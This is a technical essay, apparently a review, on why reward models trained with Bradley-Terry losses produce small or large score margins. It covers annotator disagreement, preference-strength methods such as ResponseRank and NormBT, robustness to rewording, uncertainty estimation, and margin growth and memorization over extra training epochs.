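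Reward models should give smaller margins to pairs that divide annotators than to pairs on which everyone agrees, but the models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not. The researchers measured how well a small margin identifies a divided pair, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on each annotator's label separately, which in principle gave them information about where annotators disagreed. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.49. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, it still gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 0.76, not far below the 0.84 it gave on pairs with high agreement.

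The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Two responses that both ask what kind of running the user wants are nearly the same text, so a network will tend to score them alike. A response of 356 words and one of 53 are very different texts, and people may be split over them because some like detail and others don't. To give that pair a small margin, the network would have to learn that the difference is large and that opinions on it cancel out. A small margin is right for both pairs, but it is probably much harder to learn for the second.

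### Learning how strong a preference is

Several recent methods add information about the strength of a preference. ResponseRank, by Kaufmann and colleagues, sorts comparisons by a signal of strength, such as how many annotators agreed or how quickly a person answered. It compares signals only within groups where they should mean the same thing, such as one annotator's answers, because some people answer faster than others. Training then encourages larger margins for stronger preferences.

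Take two comparisons, the first with the stronger preference, and call their margins Δ₁ and Δ₂. The loss is

−log [exp(Δ₁) / (exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) + 1)] − log [exp(Δ₂) / (exp(Δ₂) + 1)].

The 1 stands for an imaginary item with a margin of zero, which is always ranked last, so the loss pushes both margins above zero. With a margin of 2 for the stronger preference and 0.5 for the weaker one, the ResponseRank loss is 0.78. Swapping the margins raises it to 1.93. The pairwise ranking loss totals 0.60 either way because it does not take preference strength into account. If a group contains only one comparison, the ResponseRank loss reduces to the pairwise ranking loss.

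The choice of signal mattered a great deal. On MultiPref, using agreement among the four annotators raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training, and matched ordinary training with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times did not help, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent filling in reasons and ratings. Agreement was the best signal, but it is expensive to collect because several people must label the same pair.

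Even a perfectly known split leaves open why people disagree. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the noise in people's judgments varies between prompts:

P(first preferred) = σ(difference in quality / noise).

If two responses differ in quality by 1 and the noise in judging them is 1, the better one is chosen 73 percent of the time. The rate is the same for a difference of 3 with a noise of 3, so we can infer only the ratio of difference to noise from choices between two responses. A small margin from an ordinary reward model may therefore mean that the responses are about equally good, or that one is clearly better but the prompt makes it hard to judge.

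Khorasani and colleagues use annotators' ratings of preference strength to help separate the two, and train a small network to estimate a noise scale from the prompt. They apply this to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. A language model trained with the estimated scale won 57.7 percent of comparisons against one trained with a constant scale, as judged by a Skywork reward model. They caution that the estimate may also reflect errors in the auxiliary models used to fit it, so it does not isolate human uncertainty.

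*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Pairwise comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all win probabilities unchanged. The method therefore adds rough labels that record whether a single response is above a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84 percent of judgments put a response above 0 and 50 percent put it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69 percent put it above 0, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In the experiments, the rough labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the predicted standard deviations depend partly on how well those models reflect human judgments.

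### One score for many people

When each response gets a single score, a margin of zero can mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half of the people strongly prefer one response and the other half strongly prefer the other. Zhang and colleagues found strong preferences in both directions in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. For such a pair, a margin near zero can correctly predict how often each response would win, but it would be a poor guide to how satisfied anyone is with either response. Fang and colleagues make the same complaint about soft labels, which a Bradley-Terry model can only reflect by shrinking the margin.

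One way around this is to train several reward functions. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, describe earlier work in which Halpern and colleagues train an ensemble whose combined predictions match the split among annotators. Each function can then score one response clearly higher than the other.

With three responses, a single score for each can fail to predict what share of people prefer one response to another. Suppose that a third of people rank A over B over C, another third B over C over A, and the rest C over A over B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The pairwise ranking loss is then lowest, at 0.693, when all three scores are equal, even though equal scores predict an even split on every pair. If each pair could have its own margin, the best margin would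 be 0.69 in favor of the majority's choice, with a loss of 0.637. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that cycles can also arise when different comparisons are decided by different qualities, such as accuracy in one and tone in another.

More pairwise labels would not always reveal what kind of disagreement causes a small margin. For example, one population might pick at random, while another is split evenly between people who rank response A over B over C and people who rank C over B over A. Both populations split 50 to 50 on every pair, so the best margins are all zero. Asking people to rank all three responses would distinguish the populations, because nobody in the second puts B first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof of the more general result that when annotators differ in type, pairwise preferences cannot identify the mix of types, and rankings of at least three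 responses are necessary.

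## When is a small score margin a failure to learn?

A small margin is a failure to learn when people would clearly agree on the better response but the model scores the two almost equally. *When Distance Distracts* prints several such pairs from RewardBench. In one, two programs look for the largest prime factor of a number n that is not prime. Both try every possible divisor j, but the correct program checks whether j is prime, while the faulty one checks n, a difference of one letter. Since n is never prime, the faulty program always returns 1. If 99 percent of people preferred the correct program, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 4.6. But the two texts are so alike that a network may give them almost the same hidden state.

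### Close hidden states and weak updates

The margin is w times the difference between the two hidden states, so a close pair gets a small margin unless w is large in the direction that separates them. Training can enlarge w in that direction or move the hidden states apart, but it does both slowly for close pairs. The slope of one pair's loss with respect to w is

−(1 − σ(Δ)) · (h of the chosen response − h of the rejected response).

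The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward head's weights has length (1 − σ(Δ)) · d, where d is the distance between the two hidden states. Unlike the prediction error 1 − σ(Δ), d does not measure how wrong the model is.

Suppose that only the linear layer is trained. With a learning rate of η, one step adds η · (1 − σ(Δ)) times the difference between the hidden states to w. The margin of the same pair then changes by

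η · (1 − σ(Δ)) · d².

The distance counts twice because it affects both the size of the change in w and the effect of that change on the margin. At a margin of 0 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step changes the margin by

0.01 × 0.5 × 1² = 0.005 if the distance is 1,

0.01 × 0.5 × 10² = 0.5 if the distance is 10.

In one step, the distant pair's win probability rises from 50 to 62 percent, while the close pair's rises to only 50.1 percent. The close pair would need about 115 steps of its own to reach a margin of 0.5. Updates from other pairs also change w, and some may reduce the close pair's margin.

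*When Distance Distracts* extends the argument to the rest of the network. A weight deeper in the network changes the margin only if it affects the two hidden states differently. If nearby hidden states respond to the weights in nearly the same way, these effects almost cancel. Under that assumption, the length of the whole gradient is at most

(1 − σ(Δ)) · k · d, with k = √(1 + (L · |w|)²),

where |w| is the length of w and L limits how fast the responses to the weights can diverge as the hidden states move apart. This is only an upper limit, so a small distance forces a weak update but a large one does not guarantee a strong update. In practice the two went together closely. For gemma-2b-it, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation between the distance and the full gradient of the margin was 0.93. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.68 at the start of training and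 0.93 later.

The paper also grouped RewardBench pairs that had nearly the same prediction error. Within each group, the gradient grew with the distance between the two responses. Reasoning pairs, which include many programs with small bugs, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients on average. The distances were much larger for chat and safety pairs. In a typical safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so the texts have little in common.

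A weak update is sometimes appropriate, since a margin near zero can be right for close pairs, such as the two replies about a running routine. We cannot tell from the distance alone whether a close pair contains a real difference. *When Distance Distracts* argues that real differences dominate in its training data because the researchers excluded pairs with identical ratings. That seems plausible for carefully curated data, but less so for data with many arbitrary labels.

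### NormBT

The paper's remedy, NormBT, gives each pair a weight that falls with the distance:

loss = −(1/N) · [v₁ · log σ(Δ₁) + … + vₙ · log σ(Δₙ)], with v = μ / (d + ε).

Here μ is a running average of the distances. After each batch, it becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average distance. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training treats v as a constant, so the gradient does not pass through it. For the linear layer, the length of the gradient becomes roughly (1 − σ(Δ)) · μ, whatever the distance.

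The running average keeps the typical weight near 1 as the hidden states move apart or together during training. Without it, reasoning accuracy on RewardBench fell to 65.0 percent, about ten points below ordinary training. Dividing by the raw distance probably also changed the overall size of the updates, which would have acted like a badly chosen learning rate.

If μ is 5 in the example above, the close pair gets a weight of 5 and the distant pair a weight of 0.5. Their margins move by 0.025 and 0.25 in the first step. NormBT evens out the changes to w, but the distant pair's margin still moves ten times as fast as the close pair's, compared with a hundred times under the ordinary loss.

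The main experiments trained both base models for one epoch on 80,000 pairs, either from Unified-Feedback, which merges several public datasets, or from Skywork's curated collection. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Base model and data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
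| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

The average gains are much smaller because the other categories changed little, and some got worse. The Llama model trained on Skywork's data lost 2.2 points on chat. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds and half as much data gave gains of 5.2 ± 2.1 points on reasoning and 1.5 ± 0.6 on average. NormBT also had a higher average than target margins and label smoothing.

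Among the RewardBench pairs that only one of the two models ordered correctly, NormBT's advantage was concentrated in pairs with close hidden states, as the gradient analysis predicts. The prime-factor pair was one of these close pairs.

Results on other benchmarks were more mixed. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences between responses, overall accuracy rose from 57.9 to 59.0 percent, but accuracy on code stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance. Scores on a programming test in another benchmark, PPE, did not improve either. If weak updates were the main obstacle to judging code, these scores should have improved. A small language model may be unable to tell that a program is wrong, no matter how large an update the pair produces in training.

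The results don't measure calibration, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. NormBT also did better when the paper's reward models picked the best of up to 402 responses, but this too depends only on the order of the scores.

In theory, NormBT does not change the best margin for any single pair. It multiplies the loss by the same weight whichever response the annotator prefers, so the loss is still lowest at a margin of ln(p / (1 − p)). But one network has to fit all the pairs, and NormBT gives close pairs more influence on how the network fits them. If many close pairs are near-duplicates with arbitrary labels, NormBT could amplify the noise, a risk the paper acknowledges.

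### Rewording can reverse a narrow lead

Rewording may reverse a correct order if the margin is small. Suppose rewording shifts each score independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 1. The margin then shifts with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A pair with a margin of 0.1 would change order 47 percent of the time, and a pair with a margin of 3 would do so less than 2 percent of the time. A shift that affects both scores equally would not change the margin.

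Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested reward models under such changes by altering RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. When a language model paraphrased the prompt and both responses, accuracy fell from 91 to 75 percent for a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, and from 88 to 80 percent for an InternLM2 reward model with 20 billion. The researchers checked only a small sample of the paraphrases by hand, so some of the drop may come from real changes in meaning.

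A change in format can matter as much as a change in wording. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, while the wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Skywork model's accuracy on these pairs fell from 95 to 73 percent, so part of the margin had evidently come from the box. InternLM2 was unaffected, so not every reward model has this weakness. Some other alterations hardly changed accuracy but changed the scores a lot.

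Small margins cannot explain all of these failures. Random shifts in the scores, however large, would lower accuracy to about 50 percent at worst. But when the researchers added the comment "# bad" to every line of correct Python code and "# good" to every line of wrong code, the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 93 to 22 percent, so the comments must have pushed the scores systematically in the wrong direction. A wide margin gives some protection against random variation in wording, but much less against a misleading cue that strongly affects the score.

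Rewording can also shrink a margin without reversing the order. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared win probabilities before and after such changes for 26 reward models. On chat pairs, replacing words in the responses with synonyms significantly lowered the win probabilities of 20 models, and translating them did so for 22. The models were more stable on maths and code. This measure is most sensitive to pairs with small margins. A drop in the margin from 1 to 0 lowers the win probability from 73 to 50 percent, while a drop from 10 to 9 lowers it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A model with very large margins can therefore look stable on this test even if its scores change a lot.

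Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to the training loss:

10 · (score of the response − score of its paraphrase)².

This model was trained to predict people's ratings directly, without the pairwise ranking loss. With the penalty, paraphrasing lowered its accuracy on chat by 1.4 points instead of 5.0. Accuracy across all the altered chat pairs rose from 78.3 to 82.6 percent, but accuracy on the original pairs fell from 93.6 to 90.5 percent. The penalty teaches a network to give similar scores to very different texts that mean the same thing, whereas judging the prime-factor programs requires it to give very different scores to two nearly identical texts.

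### Disagreement among people and lack of knowledge

A margin near zero can mean that people are divided over a pair, or that the model has not learned which response they prefer. Statisticians call the randomness in people's choices aleatoric uncertainty, and a lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving (2022) explain in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. For example, a thousand more labels could help a model learn to spot a bug, but they would not make people agree on how long a reply should be.

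You can't tell from a single small margin whether the model failed to learn or people are divided over that pair. If all the weights in the linear layer are zero, the model gives every pair a margin of 0 and a win probability of 50 percent. A perfectly trained model gives the same output for a pair on which people are evenly split.

Repeated labels for the same pair can show whether a small margin is a failure to learn. If people were evenly split over the prime-factor programs, ten of them would all choose the same one only 1 time in 512. Ten identical answers would therefore be strong evidence that a margin near zero is a failure to learn, while a six-to-four split would be compatible with it.

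Comparing several models can provide evidence about whether a small margin is a failure to learn, without new labels. Suppose that ten reward models, trained from different starting weights, all give one pair a win probability of 50 percent. For another pair, five give 90 percent and five give 10 percent, so the average is also 50 percent. The entropy of a prediction p, −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p), measures how uncertain it is. Each model's prediction has an entropy of about 0.69 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

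| Measure | All ten at 50% | Five at 90%, five at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the ten predictions | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.368 |

The average entropy of the models' predictions estimates how divided people are. The entropy of the averaged prediction minus this average entropy measures how much the models' predictions differ from each other. A large value suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

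*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses this distinction to save on labels while training a language model. Each reward model in a group votes for the best of 20 responses to a prompt. If the votes are scattered, the method pays for a label. Otherwise, it uses the group's own label. It also discards pairs with an average entropy above 0.6 as too ambiguous. For a single model, an entropy above 0.6 means a win probability between 29 and 71 percent, or a score margin within about 0.9 of zero. This rule would discard the pair on which all ten models give 50 percent and keep the other pair. With the same number of paid labels, AERO trained better language models than three other methods in tests on models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

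However, such a rule can also discard pairs that every model has failed to learn. If the hidden states of the two prime-factor programs are nearly the same, all ten models may give about 50 percent, as they should for a pair on which people are evenly split.

Low variance across reward models is most misleading when the models share their hidden states. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) trained ten linear layers on top of one frozen version of gemma-2b-it. The variance of the margin across the ten layers averaged 2.37 for chat pairs but only 0.09 for reasoning pairs. Every layer multiplies its weights by the same difference between the two responses' hidden states, so the variance shrinks with the square of the distance between those states. If the layers differ about equally in all directions, the responses in a reasoning pair would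 only have to be about five times closer together than those in a chat pair to produce this gap. *When Distance Distracts* found that reasoning pairs were the closest, so their low variance may partly reflect that closeness rather than reliable knowledge about reasoning.

Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement between reward models indicates a lack of knowledge. They trained one reward model on all the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues and used its win probabilities to generate new labels, so they knew the true win probability for every pair. They then trained groups of models on some of these labels. The correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36. The models in each group all started from the same pretrained language model, which probably made them too similar.

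With real human labels, Gleave and Irving also tried to choose the most useful pairs to label. Choosing pairs with win probabilities closest to 50 percent worked no better than choosing at random. They suspect people were divided on many of these pairs, so one more label taught the model little. Choosing the pairs on which the models disagreed most did not help either.

Another approach is to give each score a range. *RewardUQ* (2026) combines the ranges of two scores into a lowest and a highest plausible win probability. If the scores are 2.1 and 2.0, the margin is 0.1. If each score could be off by 0.01, the margin lies between 0.08 and 0.12 and the win probability between 52 and 53 percent, so the model is predicting a near-even split with some confidence. If each score could be off by 1.5, the margin lies between −2.9 and 3.1, and the win probability could be anywhere from 5 to 96 percent.

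Separate ranges for the two scores can exaggerate the uncertainty about the margin, because errors shared by both scores cancel when one is subtracted from the other. For the reasoning pairs of Banerjee and colleagues, the variance of the chosen response's score averaged 4.71, about 50 times the variance of the margin. *RewardUQ* adds a training loss term that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, which should limit these shared errors.

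The meaning of disagreement between reward models also depends on how they were trained. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern et al., 2025) fits eight reward models together so that their combined choices match the shares of people preferring each response. Disagreement among these models is meant to represent divided opinion. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the variance across a group of models to measure lack of knowledge, and the spread of repeated human ratings of the same item to measure disagreement among people. Most large preference datasets lack such repeated ratings.

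## Why does longer training widen the margins?

If a model can order every training pair correctly, no finite margin gives the lowest loss. Each additional pass over the same pairs lowers the loss by moving the scores further apart, even after the order has stopped changing. New pairs have a different effect because some of their labels contradict the old ones.

### No finite minimum

Take a model that orders all its training pairs correctly, and multiply its scores by a constant c greater than 1. Every margin Δ becomes cΔ, which is larger because Δ is positive, so the loss of every pair falls:

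log(1 + exp(−cΔ)) < log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

If every margin is 2, the average loss is 0.127. Doubling the scores lowers it to 0.018, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.0003. Further doubling brings the loss closer to zero, but it stays above zero for any finite scores.

If even one pair is misordered, scaling up the scores lowers the loss only up to a point. Model B in the earlier comparison gets 10 percent of its pairs wrong, and multiplying its scores by 1.18 lowers its loss from 0.175 to 0.171. Increasing the factor further adds more loss on the misordered pairs than it removes from the others.

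If every response had a free score of its own, a typical preference dataset would be separable and all its margins would be infinite. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) restates the known condition for Bradley-Terry scores of individual items, such as chess players, to stay finite: however the players are divided into two groups, someone in the second group must have beaten someone in the first. A player who has won every match violates this condition, and that player's score can go to infinity. In a typical preference dataset, each prompt comes with two responses and one label, so every chosen response has won its only match and violates the condition in the same way.

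A reward model is more restricted because one set of weights has to produce all the scores. For example, it can't fit two identical pairs with opposite labels. But a network with billions of weights can often distinguish all its training pairs, and then it can fit even labels most people would disagree with.

### Fresh labels and repeated labels

Suppose that 73 percent of people prefer the first of two responses, so the best margin is about 1. At that margin, a label in favor of the first response pushes the margin up with a gradient of size 0.27, and a label in favor of the second pushes it down with 0.73. If every training step uses a new person's label, the average push is

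0.73 × 0.27 − 0.27 × 0.73 = 0,

and the margin settles near 1. If training reuses one person's label instead, every step pushes the same way, and the push weakens but never reaches zero.

Most datasets have one label per pair, so fresh labels have to come from similar pairs. During the first epoch, each label is new when training reaches it, so the average update lowers the expected loss on new pairs from the same source. From the second epoch on, training can also lower the loss by fitting the particular labels it has already used.

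*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) proves that the scores with the lowest loss converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, if the set of responses and the chance of comparing each pair stay fixed. Preference datasets rarely grow this way, because more comparisons usually means more prompts and responses.

### How fast a margin grows

For one pair with one hard label, we can calculate the growth exactly. Treat training as gradient flow, a continuous process in which the weights move downhill all the time instead of in steps. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(Δ), which equals 1 / (1 + exp(Δ)), so

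dΔ/dt = k / (1 + exp(Δ)).

Here t is the learning rate times the number of steps, and k measures how strongly the margin responds to changes in the weights. If only the linear layer is trained, k is the squared distance between the two hidden states. If the whole network is trained, k is the squared length of the margin's gradient with respect to all the weights, and treating it as constant is an approximation. Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(Δ) and integrating from a margin of zero gives

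Δ + exp(Δ) = 1 + kt.

The last column of the table assumes that only the linear layer is trained, with hidden states a distance of 1 apart and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Score margin | kt | Loss | Steps on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.313 | 270 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.127 | 840 |
| 4 | 58 | 0.018 | 5,800 |
| 6 | 408 | 0.0025 | 41,000 |
| 8 | 2,988 | 0.0003 | 299,000 |

Raising the margin from 0 to 2 takes 8.4 units of kt, while raising it from 4 to 6 takes about 350. Once the margin is large, exp(Δ) far exceeds the other terms, so the margin is close to ln(kt) and the loss is close to 1/(kt). Training ten times as long then divides the loss by ten but adds only 2.3 to the margin.

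Real training differs from gradient flow in two ways. A pair gets only one step of its own per epoch, so much of its margin has to come from updates on other pairs. Engineers also usually train reward models with the optimizer Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. When the gradients shrink, the divisor shrinks too, so the steps may slow down less than they do under gradient flow.

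### Easy pairs end up furthest apart

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent drives every margin to infinity if some choice of weights orders every pair correctly and the learning rate is small enough. In their model, the margin is the dot product of a weight vector and a feature vector, just as a reward model's margin is the dot product of the linear layer's weights and the difference between two hidden states.

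If weights v order every pair correctly, adding a small multiple of v to the current weights at any point in training increases every margin and so lowers the loss. The slope of the loss therefore can't be zero at any finite weights, so training never reaches a point where the updates stop.

Soudry and colleagues also found the direction in which the weights grow. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ · log t + remainder,

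where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. The direction of ŵ is called the maximum-margin solution, and a support vector machine would find the same one. "Margin" here is relative to the length of the weights: this direction leaves the most room for the pair that has the least. Doubling the weights doubles all the score margins but doesn't change the relative margin.

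Late in training, almost all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest margins, so these pairs determine the direction of the updates. The same updates also widen the margins of easy pairs. Suppose the responses in two pairs differ along the same direction, by 1 in the hard pair and by 3 in the easy pair. The easy pair's margin is then always three times the hard pair's. When the hard pair's margin reaches 4, the easy pair's is 12, although its own gradient at that point is only about 0.000006.

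This may partly explain why the smaller Skywork model's scores for its two answers to the apple problem were 22.88 points apart. By the growth formula, a pair on its own would need a kt of about 8.6 billion to reach that margin.

The loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls much more slowly, as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues see this as a reason to continue training after the loss has become tiny, and illustrate it with an image classifier trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

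| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the classifier made fewer mistakes. If the maximum-margin solution gets a validation example wrong, that example's negative margin grows in size with log t, as the other margins do, and so does its loss. One such example is enough to make the validation loss grow without limit. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend deciding when to stop by the validation error rate rather than the validation loss. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, adds that the standard guarantees improve as the relative margin widens, which is another reason to expect fewer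 mistakes on new data.

I would be careful about applying this advice to preference data. Almost all the labels in CIFAR-10 are right, so fitting them all does little harm. But if a quarter of the preference labels record the minority's choice, a model that fits every label has to rank those pairs against the majority. Those pairs are probably hard to fit, so many would be among the pairs with the smallest margins, which determine the direction of the weights.

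The theorem also assumes fixed hidden states and plain gradient descent. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam also reached zero training errors but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction.

### One label against a thousand

Zhu and colleagues use an example with three options to show how much damage a single label can do. The true scores are 1 for the first option and 0 for the other two, so the first should beat either of the others 73 percent of the time. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between the first and second options, but only one between the first and third.

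The thousand comparisons between the first and second options determine their score difference well. If the first option wins 731 of them, the loss is lowest at a difference of ln(731/269), or 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.07. The single comparison between the first and third options has only one label, so it can't recover the true difference of 1. The first option wins it with a probability of 73 percent, and the loss is then lowest when that option scores infinitely far above the third. If the third option wins, which has a probability of 27 percent, the difference goes to minus infinity. The third option then has the highest score of all, though it is no better than the second.

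However, the wrong label takes time to have this effect. Suppose that all three scores start at 0 and move down the slope of the average loss. At t = 10, the first option is about 1 ahead of the second and about 0.5 ahead of the third, because half of the gap to the second came from raising the first option's score. The wrong label makes up only a thousandth of the average loss, so it takes until about t = 600 to reverse this lead. If training stops between these two times, the first option still has the highest score.

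Zhu and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which the fitted scores have at least a 9 percent chance of having an expected loss on new comparisons that exceeds the true scores' loss by an arbitrarily large amount. In their construction, each comparison has a 1/n chance of being between the first and third options. This pair is compared exactly once about 37 percent of the time, and the label is wrong in 27 percent of those cases, so the chance of a single, wrongly labeled comparison is about 10 percent.

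"Arbitrarily large" applies only when training minimizes the loss completely. If training stops when the wrong difference reaches −10, the rare pair adds only about 0.007 to the expected loss with 1,000 comparisons. The example matters for reward models because almost every pair in a preference dataset has a single label, like the rare pair. Similar pairs offer some protection, as the 1,000 comparisons do at first, but long training can override it. Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the hard labels with the model's own predictions.

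### Where the growth happens in a language model

In the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the hidden states are fixed and the weights of the linear layer grow. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found nearly the opposite in language models. They write the margin as a product of three factors:

Δ = |w| · d · cos ψ,

where |w| is the length of the linear layer's weight vector, d is the distance between the two hidden states, and ψ is the angle between w and the difference of the hidden states.

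The reward models were based on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, two families of language models, and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training, |w| was still close to 1, its expected value at the random start. In the two 3-billion-parameter models with plots of d, the distance between a pair's hidden states, d grew steadily during training. Its spread across pairs grew too, with a long tail of pairs very far apart. Since the cosine is at most 1, a margin of 6 requires hidden states at least 6 apart when |w| is 1.

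Hong and colleagues attribute the stable length of w to its small gradient, which is the prediction error times the distance between the hidden states. The error is large at the start of training, when the hidden states are close together, and small by the time they have moved apart. It probably also matters that the linear layer has only a few thousand weights, while the rest of the network has billions that can move the hidden states.

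The long tail fits the finding in *When Distance Distracts* that distant pairs get larger updates. Pairs that start far apart may move further apart, which makes their updates larger still. The finding also means that k in the growth formula is not constant but rises with the distance. If the growth is mostly in the hidden states, limiting only the length of w would probably do little to stop it.

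In these experiments, another reward model, ArmoRM, labeled the preferences instead of human annotators, so the labels did not vary from person to person. The hidden states can therefore move apart even when there is little or no human disagreement to memorize, as expected from a loss without a finite minimum. Hong and colleagues propose limiting this spread by penalizing batches whose scores do not sum to zero.

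### What the training curves look like

In the training curves Wang and colleagues published for their reward model, performance on the training and validation pairs rose almost together during the first epoch. Afterwards it kept rising on the training pairs, but on the validation pairs it stopped improving and declined a little. With about 153,000 training pairs and 32 pairs per step, one epoch takes roughly 4,800 steps. On the original validation labels, performance peaked at around 4,500 steps, close to the end of the first epoch.

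By about 10,000 steps, or two epochs, most win probabilities were close to 0 or 1 on both the training and validation pairs, so the margins must have moved far from zero, whether positive or negative. But another plot from the same project shows the scores jumping at the end of each epoch while the difference between chosen and rejected responses stays about the same. Wang and colleagues call this reward inflation.

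The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Scores can inflate without any change in the margins if both scores in a pair rise together. An average margin can also stay the same while the individual margins spread out, as in this invented example:

| | Pairs in the right order | Pairs in the wrong order | Average margin | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 75%, with a margin of 3 | 25%, with a margin of −1 | 2 | 0.36 |
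| Later in training | 70%, with a margin of 5 | 30%, with a margin of −5 | 2 | 1.51 |

The average margin is 2 in both cases, but the chosen responses' win probabilities move from 0.95 and 0.27 to 0.993 and 0.007, so nearly all of them end up close to 0 or 1.

This explanation works well for validation pairs, many of which stay in the wrong order, but less well for training pairs. Once a model fits nearly all its training labels with win probabilities near 1, nearly all the training margins are large and positive, so their average is too. The unchanged difference therefore probably comes from validation pairs, or from a stage when the model still ordered many training pairs incorrectly.

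Wang and colleagues also trained a model on only the 10% of pairs with the largest average margins. Its training loss quickly fell to almost zero, while its loss on the validation pairs rose. They suspect the model had learned surface patterns. Such pairs are easy to separate, so a model can lower its loss by giving more and more weight to a few features that the chosen responses share.

Training loss curves give more direct evidence that later epochs fit individual labels. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion parameters for three epochs on two human preference datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and COMMUNITY (about 137,000). The training loss dropped sharply at each boundary between epochs. If a model learned only general patterns, its loss should fall gradually, so a sudden drop just when the pairs start to repeat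 suggests that the model has retained something about the labels of particular pairs.

Validation loss and accuracy were best after the first epoch. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on COMMUNITY. These drops are modest, given that the models had by then memorized much of their training data.

For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 models on different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other five. They could then compare each pair's win probability with and without training on it. The win probability of pairs in the training data rose with the gap between the user's ratings of the two responses, but for pairs left out, the gap made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorize the wrong pairs, because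 they widen the margins on easy pairs instead of learning the difficult ones.

The maximum-margin argument predicts wide margins on easy pairs, but it can't fully explain why the rating gap predicts performance much better on training pairs than on unseen ones. A direction shared by many pairs should also widen the margins of easy pairs that the model has never seen. On PRISM, part of the effect may come from the training loss, which included a target margin that grew with the rating gap. But the COMMUNITY models had no target margin and showed the same pattern, with the rating gap estimated from other users' annotations.

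A smaller repeat of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The larger model memorized slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. All these models used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Earlier studies cited by Verhoeven and colleagues found that such methods memorize less than full training does, so a fully trained reward model might fit individual labels even faster.

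### Why many projects train for one epoch

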